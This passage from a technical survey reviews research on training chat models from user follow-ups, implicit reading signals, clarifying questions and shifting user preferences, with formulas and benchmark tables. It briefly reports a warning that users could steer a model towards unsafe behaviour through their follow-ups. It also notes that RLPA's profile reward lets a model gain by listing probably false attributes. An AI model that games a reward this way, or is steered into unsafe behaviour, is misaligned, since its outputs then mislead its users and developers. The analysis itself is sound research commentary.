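The methods described so far need something to label the messages, write a better reply or filter the results. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs none of these. It is based on the idea that a model can often fix its reply when given the user's reaction, so its own probabilities already contain information about what was wrong.

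Let $x$ be the conversation so far, $y$ the model's reply and $o$ the user's next message. The method calculates the probability of each token of the reply twice. The first calculation uses the conversation as it was. For the second, the researchers add the user's next message to the prompt, with a note that it is a future message and should guide the answer. The score of the $i$-th token is the logarithm of the ratio:

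$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

Here $y_{<i}$ is the part of the reply before that token. Training raises the probability of tokens with positive scores and lowers the probability of tokens with negative scores. This amounts to self-distillation, in which a model learns to match the probabilities of a teacher that is the same model with the follow-up included in its input.

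In one example, the user asks whether water is wet and requests a "YES" or "NO" answer. The model replies, "YES, water is wet," and the user writes, "I said YES or NO only." Given this complaint, "YES" is still a good first word, but the rest of the sentence becomes much less probable. If the probability of the comma fell from 0.6 to 0.03, for instance, its score would be −3.0. The method can therefore penalise the unwanted words and keep the answer, whereas DPO would treat the whole reply as the rejected response.

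If the user changes the subject, the follow-up should have little effect on the probabilities. When a user asked for an email and then for 27 times 4, the scores for the email were close to zero. The method therefore needs no separate step to detect feedback, which is useful because the detectors performed badly.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a part of WildChat selected for containing feedback. The conversations provided about 50,000 examples of a reply and the user's follow-up. The table shows scores before and after training. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the hard prompts in Arena-Hard mainly cover mathematics and coding, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

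| Model | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Arena-Hard: hard prompts | Arena-Hard: creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B, before preference training | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B, after preference training | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

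Most scores rose, but usually by only a point or two. The large gain on AlpacaEval was for Qwen3-4B, the model the researchers used to choose the learning rate, so that gain may be somewhat inflated. Qwen3-4B also had the only clear loss, from 9.0 to 7.8 on the hard prompts. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 random WildChat conversations instead, its AlpacaEval score still rose, to 50.7, but its score on the hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

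A control experiment rules out the explanation that the trained models simply learned to imitate GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which wrote the replies in the logs. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate those replies directly halved its AlpacaEval score, to 18.9.

The method is only approximate when it learns from old logs of other models' replies, because it should score replies that the model itself wrote. Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested live learning with simulated users, and Qwen3-4B adapted to a user within about 50 exchanges. The simulated users commented on the style of every reply, which real users rarely do.

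### What the self-distillation score rewards

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their score equals the user's hidden reward for the reply minus a normalising term. I.e., the method would be maximising what the user wants. One of the assumptions is that the model treats the follow-up as evidence in the way Bayes' rule prescribes:

$$\pi(y\mid x,o)\propto\pi(y\mid x)\,p(o\mid x,y)$$

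This reasoning seems wrong for complaints. The user is more likely to write "I said YES or NO only" after "YES, water is wet" than after "YES". By Bayes' rule, the complaint should make the longer reply *more* probable, so training would reinforce the mistake. The method presumably works because the model is prompted to use the message as guidance rather than infer which reply would have provoked it. The experiments therefore support the method better than the derivation does.

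The formula also seems to penalise useful clarifying questions. Suppose the model responds to the speech request by asking whether the tone should be light or serious, and the user answers, "Light." Given that answer, the model would be less likely to start with a question, so the question gets a negative score, even though it was a good reply because the model didn't have the answer yet. Kleine Buening and colleagues' benchmarks wouldn't reveal this because they don't include a user who can answer. A developer could check by measuring how often the model asks questions before and after training.

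The method also provides no way to determine whether the model should satisfy a user. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that people could use their follow-ups to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour.

### Using the disliked reply as a bad example

DRIFT, Wang and colleagues' method (the name is an acronym and doesn't refer to changing preferences), uses complaints mainly to find bad replies. The reply the user disliked becomes the loser of a DPO pair. The winner is a new reply that the model in training generates when prompted with the complaint and an instruction to improve. After each round of training, the improved model generates new winners, while the losers stay the same.

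The researchers used WildFeedback, in which GPT-4 had labelled about 12% of conversations as showing dissatisfaction and 5% as showing satisfaction. They first trained the model on 491 conversations in which a dissatisfied user became satisfied after a revision, then ran two rounds of DRIFT on about 11,000 disliked replies. On WildBench, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 48.7 to 51.7 and Qwen2.5-14B's from 55.1 to 58.3.

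The 7B model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.7% to 46.6%, but only from 39.7% to 42.7% after adjusting for response length. Training on the 491 initial conversations alone had already raised the adjusted rate to 42.1%, so DRIFT added only 0.6 points.

Training a model to prefer the replies that satisfied users worked badly. A method called SPIN uses these as the preferred replies and the model's own new replies as the rejected ones. With SPIN, the 7B model's WildBench score fell to 42.9 after one round and 37.9 after two. The age of the preferred replies probably explains this more than users' taste does, since they came from older GPT models and SPIN was training a newer model to imitate them.

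The same fact may explain much of DRIFT's success. Its losers are old replies and its winners are new ones from a stronger model, so the winner is often better whatever the user wrote. Two results support this explanation. When the researchers hid the complaint and the instruction from the model writing the winners, the scores changed little. DRIFT also gave similar gains with UltraFeedback, a dataset with no user reactions, where the losers were replies that GPT-4 had rated lower. With this data, the 14B model scored 59.3 on WildBench, slightly higher than with real complaints.

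The complaints could still help by identifying which replies are bad. A developer could test this by choosing DRIFT's rejected replies at random from the same logs, rather than by user complaints. If the gains stayed the same, the complaints would have contributed nothing.

### Users who write nothing

All these methods depend on a follow-up message, so they learn nothing from the user who takes the third draft of the speech and leaves. Users' behavior while reading might fill part of this gap. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and webcam-tracked gaze of 59 paid crowd workers as they read replies from chat models. In 695 cases, a worker saw two replies side by side and said which was better.

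Reward models that saw only the text predicted these choices correctly about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. A simple statistical model that used mouse and gaze data reached 64%. People tended to spend longer on the reply they preferred and to read more of it. Mouse data was more useful than gaze data, especially for long replies, because people had to scroll to read them. Removing the gaze data lowered accuracy to 63%, while removing the mouse data lowered it to 61%.

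The gain is probably smaller than nine points. The researchers picked the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the cases they later tested on, which tends to inflate accuracy. Without this selection, the model was 61% accurate.

They then used the predicted choices to train eight small language models with a version of DPO, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the models' responses from 1 to 10. Training on predictions from text alone improved the average score by 0.12, and training on predictions from text and mouse data improved it by 0.35. Adding gaze data reduced the gain to 0.19, even though it had made the predictions more accurate. Training on the workers' actual choices improved the score by only 0.11. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the predictions, unlike the actual choices, came with a degree of confidence, so training could concentrate on the clear cases.

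This evidence is early, and it comes from people who had to ask at least three questions and spend at least 90 seconds reading. The researchers also split the conversations into single turns, so they didn't test whether reading behaviour predicts how a session ends. Someone who reads the third draft of the speech to the end may like it, or may be looking for a part worth saving. Using this data also raises a privacy problem, since most people don't expect a chat model's developer to learn from how they move the mouse.

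### Why the results seem to disagree

Liu and colleagues found that the content of complaints can make a model worse, while Jin, Kleine Buening and their colleagues trained on that content and got better models. Much of this disagreement comes from what each team compared. Liu and colleagues compared replies written with the complaint in view against GPT-4o-mini's fresh replies, which are already strong training data. Kleine Buening and colleagues compared their trained models with the untrained ones, which are easier to beat. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, Mistral also improved greatly over its untrained version, even on WildBench, but it improved more when the teacher didn't see the complaints.

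The results are closer when we look only at what the follow-up's content added. It added several points in Jin and colleagues' test with held-out users, where the judge knew what each user liked. It added about one point or less on their standard tests, made little difference in DRIFT, and worsened performance on WildBench in Liu and colleagues' experiments. We would expect roughly this pattern if many complaints are about one user's wishes, because a test without that user can't measure whether a response meets them.

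Self-distillation fits this pattern less well, because it uses only the follow-up and still improved most scores on standard tests. It may be better at extracting the useful part, since it changes individual tokens and unrelated messages mostly don't affect it. The starting model could matter too. Kleine Buening and colleagues think their method works best when the model is good at interpreting follow-ups, which would explain why Qwen3-8B improved on every test and Qwen3-4B improved on only some. But Qwen3-4B also had by far the largest gain on AlpacaEval, so capability can't be the whole explanation.

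Kleine Buening and colleagues may have missed the harm that Liu and colleagues saw on WildBench, because they didn't use that benchmark. The small losses on Arena-Hard's hard prompts might be the same effect, since both benchmarks include demanding tasks, or they might be noise.

The most informative experiment for separating these explanations would be to train one model on the same conversations with each method, once with the real follow-ups and once with follow-ups swapped between conversations. Any gain that remained after the swap couldn't come from what users said about the replies. Repeating this with a stronger teacher, with the model as its own teacher, and with several starting models would show how much the choice of teacher and starting model matters.

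A developer could also separate complaints that repeat part of the request from complaints that add a new wish. If the explanation above for the WildBench results is right, training on the first kind should raise WildBench scores and training on the second should lower them. The second kind would still be useful for learning about that particular user, or which requests are vague enough to need a clarifying question.

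A benchmark of individual replies can't show whether conversations go better. To find out, a developer would have to give the trained model to real users and compare whole sessions. The developer would also have to ask at least some users who left without commenting whether they got the help they wanted, because a drop in complaints could mean that more dissatisfied users were leaving silently.

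## Acting when the user's preferences are uncertain

A chat model may not know what a user wants for several reasons, and asking a question doesn't help with all of them. Four cases can arise in the retirement speech example:

- Unstated preference: the user wants a light speech but hasn't written that.
- Ambiguous wording: the user asks for "a lighter draft", which could mean a funnier one or a shorter one.
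- Unformed preference: the user has never given a speech like this and has no view about the tone until they see a draft.
- Noisy report: the user asks for a formal speech but would choose a casual one if they saw both.

Asking the user a question can reveal an unstated preference or clarify ambiguous wording, because the user already knows the answer. It can only partly correct a noisy report, since the second answer may repeat the mistake in the first. If the user hasn't formed a preference, a question can't uncover one, but it may prompt them to form one.

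When users' descriptions of their preferences are noisy, offering them choices may work better. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared people's written prompts with choices they made. As few as two choices predicted a person's preferences as well as their prompt did. People also misjudged which method worked better and often picked the less accurate one.

Tests of clarifying questions tend to leave out users who haven't yet formed a preference, because a simulated user usually has a goal from the start. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), for instance, the simulated user is told "You know what you meant" and dismisses any question that its background information can't answer.

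### When asking pays

We can describe what the model knows as a belief, which gives a probability $b(\theta)$ to each preference $\theta$ the user might have. When the user writes a message $o$, Bayes' rule updates the belief:

$$b'(\theta)\propto b(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta)$$

Suppose the model starts with a 50% belief that the user wants a light speech. The user mentions that the colleague hates a fuss, and people who want a light speech are twice as likely to write this as people who want a solemn one. The model's belief should then rise to 67%, and a second hint of the same strength would raise it to 80%. This calculation assumes that the preference stays the same, so a model that allows for changes would have to give old hints less weight.

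In the earlier example, a session was worth 1 if it started with the right draft, 0.6 if it started with the wrong one, and 0.9 if the model asked first. If the likelier tone has probability $p$, writing that draft at once is worth

$$p\times 1+(1-p)\times 0.6=0.6+0.4p$$

Asking is better when this is less than 0.9, which happens when $p$ is below 0.75. The model should therefore ask at 50% and after one hint, but write the draft after two hints.

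More generally, let $c$ be the loss from interrupting the user with a question and $L$ the loss from a wrong draft. Asking is better when $p<1-c/L$. This threshold falls as $c$ increases and rises as $L$ increases.

| Cost of asking | Loss from a wrong draft | Ask when $p$ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.875 |
| 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.625 |
| 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.875 |

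With only two possible tones, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 50%, so the model should never ask if the penalty for asking is 0.20.

Noisy answers lower the threshold too. If the user's answer is right with probability $a$, asking is worthwhile when $p<a-c/L$. With the original values of $c$ and $L$ and answers that are right 90% of the time, the threshold is 0.65. If the user has no formed preference, their answer may be no better than a coin toss at predicting which speech they end up liking. In that case the threshold is 0.25, and asking only wastes time.

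The model can also confirm its best guess ("I'll keep it light, if that's right?"). Suppose this reduces the value of the outcome by 0.05 if the guess is right, because the user only has to agree, and by 0.15 if it is wrong, because the user has to explain. Confirming then has an expected value of $0.85+0.1p$, which is better than an open question when $p$ is above 0.5 and better than drafting immediately when $p$ is below 0.83. An open question is best only when there are more than two possible tones and none has a probability above 0.5.

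Hedging means offering options, such as a light opening and a solemn one, without committing to either. If having to read both lowers the value by 0.15, hedging is worth 0.85 whichever the user wants. Asking is worth more, 0.9, if the user can answer reliably. But if answers about tone are right only 80% of the time, asking is worth 0.82, and showing both openings is better as long as people choose reliably between them. Hedging also suits users who haven't formed a preference, because it gives them something to react to.

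These numbers are invented, but researchers use the same kind of calculation, called the value of information, in working systems. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces it to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents weigh the expected gain from each question against its burden on the user in a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. This rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, and its lead was largest where questions were burdensome.

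The hard part is measuring how much a question burdens the user. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) argues that counting questions isn't enough, and adds one penalty for the effort of reading each question and another for questions of little value. *LHAW* (2026) varied the burden by telling an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 whom it was working for. When the user was a busy executive, to be interrupted only to avoid a factual failure, the agent completed 56% of the checkpoints in its tasks, compared with 64.9% when the user was a supervisor. But each question it asked the executive contributed more, as the threshold predicts, because a higher burden rules out questions with small benefits.

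### What people want when the evidence is weak

*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chat models change their approach as the evidence about a preference changes. It classifies a preference as established if the user has stated it and nothing contradicts it, uncertain if the evidence is partial or ambiguous, and revised if newer evidence has replaced it.

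In one example, a user who normally books three-star hotels asks for a hotel near a cricket ground. Her preference is established, so the model can simply suggest three-star hotels there. While planning a university reunion, she writes that she might spend more but hasn't decided, so her preference is now uncertain. By the next session, she prefers four-star hotels.

The researchers also distinguished five strategies and asked people which they preferred. Fifteen annotators, three for each of five languages, made about 1,500 choices between replies in 500 dialogues. The table shows how often they chose each strategy.

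| Strategy | What the model does | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | Acts on the known preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Elicit | Asks for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Confirm | Checks a tentative preference | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Hedge | Offers options without committing | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Recalibrate | Drops the old preference and updates | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

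Annotators clearly wanted the model to act on established preferences and not on uncertain ones, but they had no favourite among asking, confirming and hedging. They were reading other people's conversations and didn't have to answer the questions or wait for the result, so their choices may overstate how much users want a model to ask.

Dey and colleagues used these choices to decide which strategies are acceptable in each state. Only exploiting is acceptable when preferences are established. Eliciting, confirming and hedging are acceptable when preferences are uncertain, and recalibrating is also acceptable when they have been revised.

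### Recognising a good strategy without using it

The researchers then built a benchmark of 25,006 turns, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 playing 250 invented users over 10 to 14 sessions each. They tested eight models in two ways. In the multiple-choice test, the model picked one of four replies, two of which used an acceptable strategy. In the free-response test, the model wrote its own reply, and a jury of AI models identified its main strategy. The table shows how often this main strategy was acceptable, with the multiple-choice score in brackets.

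| Model | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90% (95%) | 62% (90%) | 68% (91%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% (91%) | 45% (87%) | 66% (89%) |
| Grok 4.1 | 89% (94%) | 39% (86%) | 56% (87%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85% (92%) | 35% (84%) | 52% (85%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% (89%) | 34% (79%) | 48% (80%) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85% (90%) | 29% (81%) | 38% (82%) |
| Olmo 3 7B | 80% (87%) | 28% (77%) | 31% (78%) |
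| Qwen3-8B | 75% (84%) | 22% (75%) | 24% (76%) |
| Average | 83.1% (90.3%) | 36.9% (82.4%) | 47.9% (83.5%) |

The models failed mostly by exploiting, which means acting on the information they already had. When they were free to choose a strategy, exploiting was the main one in 59% of replies where the preference was uncertain and 52% where it was revised. When told which strategy to use, they used it 95% of the time, so they could carry out the other strategies but usually didn't choose them unprompted.

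The gap between recognising and using a good strategy is probably smaller than it looks. A model that guessed would get 50% on the multiple-choice questions. If we assume a model either recognised a good reply or guessed, it recognised one about 65% of the time under uncertainty, which makes the gap 28 points instead of 45. The bad replies were also easy to spot, because the researchers had them written so that the flaw was visible in the first sentence.

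The scoring is strict about mixed replies. Suppose a model writes a light speech and adds, "Tell me if you'd like something more serious." The reply counts as a failure if the jury decides that it mainly acts on a guess, even though such a reply can be the best option when the user can easily fix a wrong draft. When Dey and colleagues accepted any reply that contained an acceptable strategy, the average rose to about 48% for uncertain preferences and 55% for revised ones. Models still did much worse than with established preferences, so the strict scoring explains only part of the gap.

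Fixed lists of acceptable strategies also don't account for how serious a mistake would be. By the threshold above, a model should sometimes act on an uncertain preference, for example when suggesting a lunch place the user can easily reject. The simulated user's verdicts give some support to this criticism of fixed lists. Under uncertainty, GPT-5.4 used an acceptable strategy most often, but the simulated user accepted only 52% of its replies, compared with 66% for Claude Opus 4.7. However, telling the models which strategy to use raised average acceptance under uncertainty from 44.4% to 58.7%, so the choice of strategy did matter to this user.

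Some of the failures on revised preferences may come from not detecting a change rather than from detecting it and responding badly. The researchers planned each change in advance, and a preference counts as revised only until the user states the new one. In the hotel example, the user's message at this stage asks for a reunion checklist and doesn't mention hotels.

### What prompting and training changed

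Dey and colleagues tried five ways to improve the replies without training. The figures are percentage-point changes in how often the main strategy was acceptable.

| Method | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions explaining the strategies | −0.8 | +3.0 | +3.5 |
| A correct list of which preferences are established, uncertain or revised | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| Reasoning step by step before replying | −1.5 | +2.7 | +3.4 |
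| Worked examples | −3.4 | +3.5 | +4.7 |
| Best of five replies | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.8 |

Telling the models that a preference was uncertain had almost no effect, so a lack of information can't be the main cause. Picking the best of five replies hardly helped either, presumably because all five usually did the same thing. Worked examples helped most, but they also made models more cautious about established preferences.

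The researchers looked for an explanation in the internal activations of four open models. One simple classifier could identify the state of the evidence from these activations with 80.5% accuracy (chance is 33.3%), and another could identify the strategy the model was about to use with 70% accuracy (chance is 20%). But the two signals were almost unrelated, and weakening or strengthening the evidence signal barely changed the strategy. The models seemed to represent the uncertainty without using it to decide how to reply.

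Dey and colleagues therefore trained the models to connect the two. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded an acceptable strategy, the simulated user's acceptance and the quality of the reply. The new method added a reward for matching people's choices:

$$r_{\text{link}}=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,\mathrm{Pref}(s)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal activation early in its reply, $P(\cdot\mid h)$ is the classifier's probability for each strategy, and $\mathrm{Pref}(s)$ is how often people chose each strategy in state $s$. The reward is highest when the two sets of probabilities match. When a preference is uncertain, the reward pushes the model away from exploiting and towards a roughly even mix of eliciting, confirming and hedging.

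On average across the four models and three states, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of acceptable strategies from 48.0% to 55.5%, and the added reward raised it to 65.5%. The simulated user's acceptance rate rose less, from about 36% to 43.5% and then 48.0%. The added reward also reduced the drop in performance on new users from 11.5 points to 6.5. These are good results for a small change to the reward, but training and testing used the same definition of a good strategy, and no person used the trained models. An average over the three states also can't rule out that the models started asking about preferences that were already known.

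### Keeping several hypotheses about the user

Dey and colleagues' benchmark tells the researchers how strong the evidence is. In an ordinary conversation, the model has to work this out. Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTrace*, do this with five hypotheses about the user, written in plain language. One might be "prefers short, practical answers". Each has a weight, and the weights change when the user chooses between replies:

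$$w_k'\propto w_k\,\hat P(\text{the user's choice}\mid h_k)$$

Here $h_k$ is the $k$-th hypothesis and $w_k$ is its weight. A language model scores each reply as if $h_k$ were true, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the scores into the probabilities $\hat P$.

Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight, that the user wants warmth and that the user wants brevity. The user chooses a long, warm speech over a short, stiff one. If the warm speech scores two points higher under the warmth hypothesis, the probability of this choice is 88%. If it scores one point lower under the brevity hypothesis, the probability is 27%. The new weights are 77% for warmth and 23% for brevity. The brevity hypothesis keeps some weight, whereas a single stored note ("likes warm speeches") would have dropped it.

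HyperTrace also rewrites hypotheses as evidence comes in, and merges near-duplicates to make room for hypotheses about other aspects of the replies. A filter skips turns that reveal little about preferences, which made up about half the turns in one dataset. At the end of a session, the method blends the weights into a long-term memory with labels for each topic. A session changes the memory more if it contained more usable choices and ended with one hypothesis clearly ahead. If all five hypotheses end with equal weight, the memory stays the same.

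Shen and colleagues tested HyperTrace on PRISM, a dataset of real people's choices between replies from different models. After 20 turns, HyperTrace predicted which reply a person would choose 61.4% of the time. The best alternative, which kept a running list of notes, was right 54.4% of the time. On a second dataset with simulated users, the figures were 37.7% and 30.4%. Without the filter, HyperTrace's accuracy on PRISM fell to 50.5%, which fits the earlier finding that many messages contain little information about a reply. When the researchers hid 80% of the choices, a lighter version of HyperTrace still reached 55.7%, compared with 45.8% for the note-keeping method.

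The PRISM result is encouraging because it comes from real people, but the accuracy after turn 20 rests on at most about 200 choices by 50 of them. The participants also chose between replies in existing conversations and never saw a reply that HyperTrace had adapted to them. Another test measured how much more similar HyperTrace's own replies were to the reply the person chose than to the closest rejected one. The average difference was just above zero on PRISM and below zero on the simulated users.

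HyperTrace needs explicit choices between replies, so it can't learn directly from feedback such as "too formal". It also doesn't decide whether to ask a question. Its largest weight may be unreliable as $p$ in the asking rule, because the weights are based on a language model's estimates and only compare the five current hypotheses with each other. If all five are wrong, one can still have a weight of 90%.

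### Training a model to build a profile

Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users*, instead train the model itself to infer a profile. In their framework, Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Alignment (RLPA), GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a hidden profile and reveals it gradually. At every turn, the model writes a reply and a list of what it believes about the user. It receives two rewards. The profile reward compares the model's list $\hat{\mathcal P}$ with the true profile $\mathcal P$:

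$$R_{\text{profile}}=\frac{2\,|\hat{\mathcal P}\cap\mathcal P|}{|\hat{\mathcal P}|+|\mathcal P|}$$

If the true profile has ten attributes and the model lists four, three of them correctly, the reward is 6/14, or 0.43. The response reward depends on whether the reply fits the model's list and is natural, relevant, logical, engaging and informative. A reply that lacks any of these last five qualities gets no reward.

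The profile reward encourages guessing. In the example, adding a fifth attribute raises the expected reward if it has more than a 21% chance of being right, so the model can gain by listing attributes that are probably false. The response reward doesn't correct this, because it compares the reply with the model's own list instead of the true profile. RLPA's profile also has no probabilities, so it records a guess the same way as something the user stated.

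Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B this way and measured how well its replies fitted simulated users over ten turns. The model averaged 73.4 out of 100, compared with 45.3 after DPO and 8.0 before any of this training. GPT-4o averaged slightly more, at 74.6, although the researchers say in their abstract that their model surpasses it. RLPA's score did rise more steadily over the conversation than GPT-4o's. With only the response reward, the model scored 66.2, and with only the profile reward it scored 45.5, so most of the benefit came from rewarding the replies. When the researchers changed the user's profile at the sixth turn, RLPA's score dipped to 70.3 and recovered to 82.4 by the ninth, while the DPO model's fell from 71.6 to 25.7.

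This evidence depends heavily on simulated users. GPT-4o-mini both played the user and scored the replies during training. Suh and colleagues' assistant, trained in this kind of set-up, improved in simulation but not with people. The simulated user also has a complete profile and behaves consistently with it, so RLPA trains the model to learn preferences the user hasn't stated, but not to handle preferences the user hasn't formed. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses a more suitable test, in which people rate their own conversations with models that researchers personalised for them.

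Unlike HyperTrace and RLPA, PersonalAgent chooses when to ask the user a question. *Towards Proactive Personalization of LLMs through Profile Customization for Individual Users* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how PersonalAgent keeps a profile with empty slots for preferences it hasn't learned. Before replying, it works out which preferences matter for the request and asks the user about any that are missing from the profile. On conversations that lacked the necessary information, it scored 68.4%, compared with 34.7% for the original model and 54.2% for the best alternative. Because every conversation in this test lacked necessary information, the test couldn't penalise needless questions. PersonalAgent also asks because a slot is empty, without calculating whether the answer would be worth interrupting the user.

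### Do questions burden people?

A model that asks whenever it is unsure could be very tiring to use. The evidence from users so far is mildly reassuring. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who answered clarifying questions felt better understood, were more satisfied and felt less need to double-check the replies. Neither trust nor the rated usefulness of the replies (5.6 with questions, 5.4 without) differed significantly.

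Evaluating the replies took no more effort with questions than without them, but this doesn't include the effort of answering the questions. People in a study also expect to spend time on the task, whereas someone with five minutes before the retirement party may not tolerate even one question.

An average can also hide large differences between people. In a small study of an interface that asks users what they want, *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) found that reactions to being asked varied more between people than between tasks. Participants also developed preferences about how the system should ask. The model therefore seems to also have to learn how much each user minds being asked. If a user ignores two questions in a row, that is evidence that they mind more, and the model should be more uncertain before it asks again.

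### Can a question create the preference it asks about?

Suppose a user wants a speech but has no view about its tone, and the model asks, "Light or solemn?" The user picks "light" because they have to pick something. The model then treats this as a preference the user had all along, though an affectionate speech that was neither light nor solemn might have suited them better.

There is evidence that the wording of a question can change the preferences people report. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment in which people compared examples of behaviour and the researchers changed only the question. One version encouraged people to judge the rewards each example collected, and the other to judge how far its decisions fell short of the best ones. As the researchers intended, the training data was more useful when the question steered people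 towards the rule that the learning method assumed.

The experiment doesn't show that people's preferences changed afterward. A changed answer could be a noisy report of the same preference, or the question could have drawn attention to something people already cared about. To find out whether a question creates a lasting preference, researchers would have to ask only some users, then compare what both groups later choose unprompted.

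Even if questions shape preferences, drafting at once can shape them too. A user who first sees a light draft of a retirement speech may come to think such a speech should be light, and may not realise that the model chose the tone. A question at least shows the user that there is a choice. When the user hasn't yet formed a preference, the model could show two or three short openings, make it easy to reject them all, and treat the user's pick as a tentative preference for this speech.

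## Noticing and following a change of preference

The belief calculations in the previous section assumed that the user wants the same thing throughout the conversation. But people change their minds, and a model that misses the change keeps following the old preference.

A preference change is a change in what the user wants, whatever caused it (the next section covers changes that the model causes). It is easy to confuse with four other things, because in each of them the latest message doesn't fit the model's earlier estimate of what the user wants. For example, a user who has been getting brief answers might write, "Can you explain that more fully?"

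| What happened | Possible story | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Preference change | The user used to like brief answers and now likes detailed ones | The earlier answers suited the user at the time, but the same answers wouldn't now |
| Correction of a misunderstanding | The user wanted detail all along | The earlier answers were already wrong when the model gave them |
| New task | The user has moved from quick facts to a tax form | Brief answers would still be right for quick facts |
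| Passing exception | The user has an exam on this topic tomorrow | The old preference returns after the exam |
| Noise | The user typed the request without much thought | The user would be just as happy with another brief answer |

These tests depend on what the user would have said earlier or would say later. The model can't observe this, so it has to rely on clues such as the reason the user gives.

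A model can easily mistake an exception to a preference for a change in it. *PairPref* (2026) tests for this mistake with pairs of situations that share a preference and a request. The model should follow the preference in one situation and set it aside in the other, although the preference is still valid in both. The test also checks whether the reply acknowledges the departure. Acknowledging it ("I'll go into more detail than usual because of the exam") lets the user object if the model has guessed wrong.

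In the retirement speech session, the user accepts the less formal second draft with "Better, thanks" and then asks for a serious tone because the colleague's husband will attend. The speech is the same, so this isn't a new task, and the user gives a reason, so the request probably isn't noise. If the user already knew the husband was coming and forgot to say so, the request corrects a misunderstanding. If they have just found out, what they want from the speech has changed, although they may have wanted it to suit the audience throughout. The request could also be an exception to a general preference for light speeches.

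The model can write the third draft without deciding whether the user was correcting the second draft or had changed their mind, because on every reading the new draft should be serious but not formal. A developer who later trains on the log should count the request against the second draft if it was a correction, but not if the user's wishes changed after the model wrote that draft.

### Reacting too slowly and too quickly

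Suppose a user wants either brief or detailed answers, and the model assigns a 90% probability to "brief". The user then sends a message, such as a request for an example, that users who want detail send 60% of the time and users who want brevity send 20% of the time. Each such message triples the odds of "detailed". If the model treats preferences as fixed, those odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9 after one message and to 9:9 after two, which is a probability of 0.50.

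Now suppose the preference may switch with probability $s$ before each message. If $b$ is the belief in "detailed", the model first allows for a switch and then applies Bayes' rule:

$$\tilde b=(1-s)\,b+s\,(1-b),\qquad b'=\frac{0.6\,\tilde b}{0.6\,\tilde b+0.2\,(1-\tilde b)}$$

With $s=0.1$, allowing for a switch raises the belief from 0.10 to 0.18, and the first message raises it to 0.40. Allowing for another switch raises it to 0.42, and the second message raises it to 0.68.

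| Chance of a switch before each message | Belief in "detailed" after one message | After two messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.78 |

The delay gets worse in a long session. Suppose earlier messages have raised the model's probability for "brief" to 99%. If the model assumes fixed preferences, it takes five new messages of this kind to make "detailed" more likely than "brief". With $s=0.1$ it takes two, because the probability of "detailed" is always at least 10% before the next message.

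The last row of the table shows the opposite error. With $s=0.3$, a single message makes the model favour detail. But a user who still wants brevity sends such a message one time in five, so we would expect two false alarms in ten messages. A model with $s=0.1$ assigns 60% probability to "brief" after the first message, and with the penalties in the earlier speech example, it should ask rather than choose a style.

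*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) is mainly a test of chat models, but it also includes some evidence on how often people's preferences change. The researchers surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. At each survey, participants described an event they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again at the following survey. In 17.5% of 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. With a threshold of two points, the figure is 45.7%. Some of the movement may just be inconsistency in how people fill in surveys, since the figure doesn't subtract changes that would have happened without the event.

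Lasting tastes therefore probably switch much less often than once in ten messages. What someone wants from a particular speech can change much faster, so a model would need a different value of $s$ for each.

### When the user states the change

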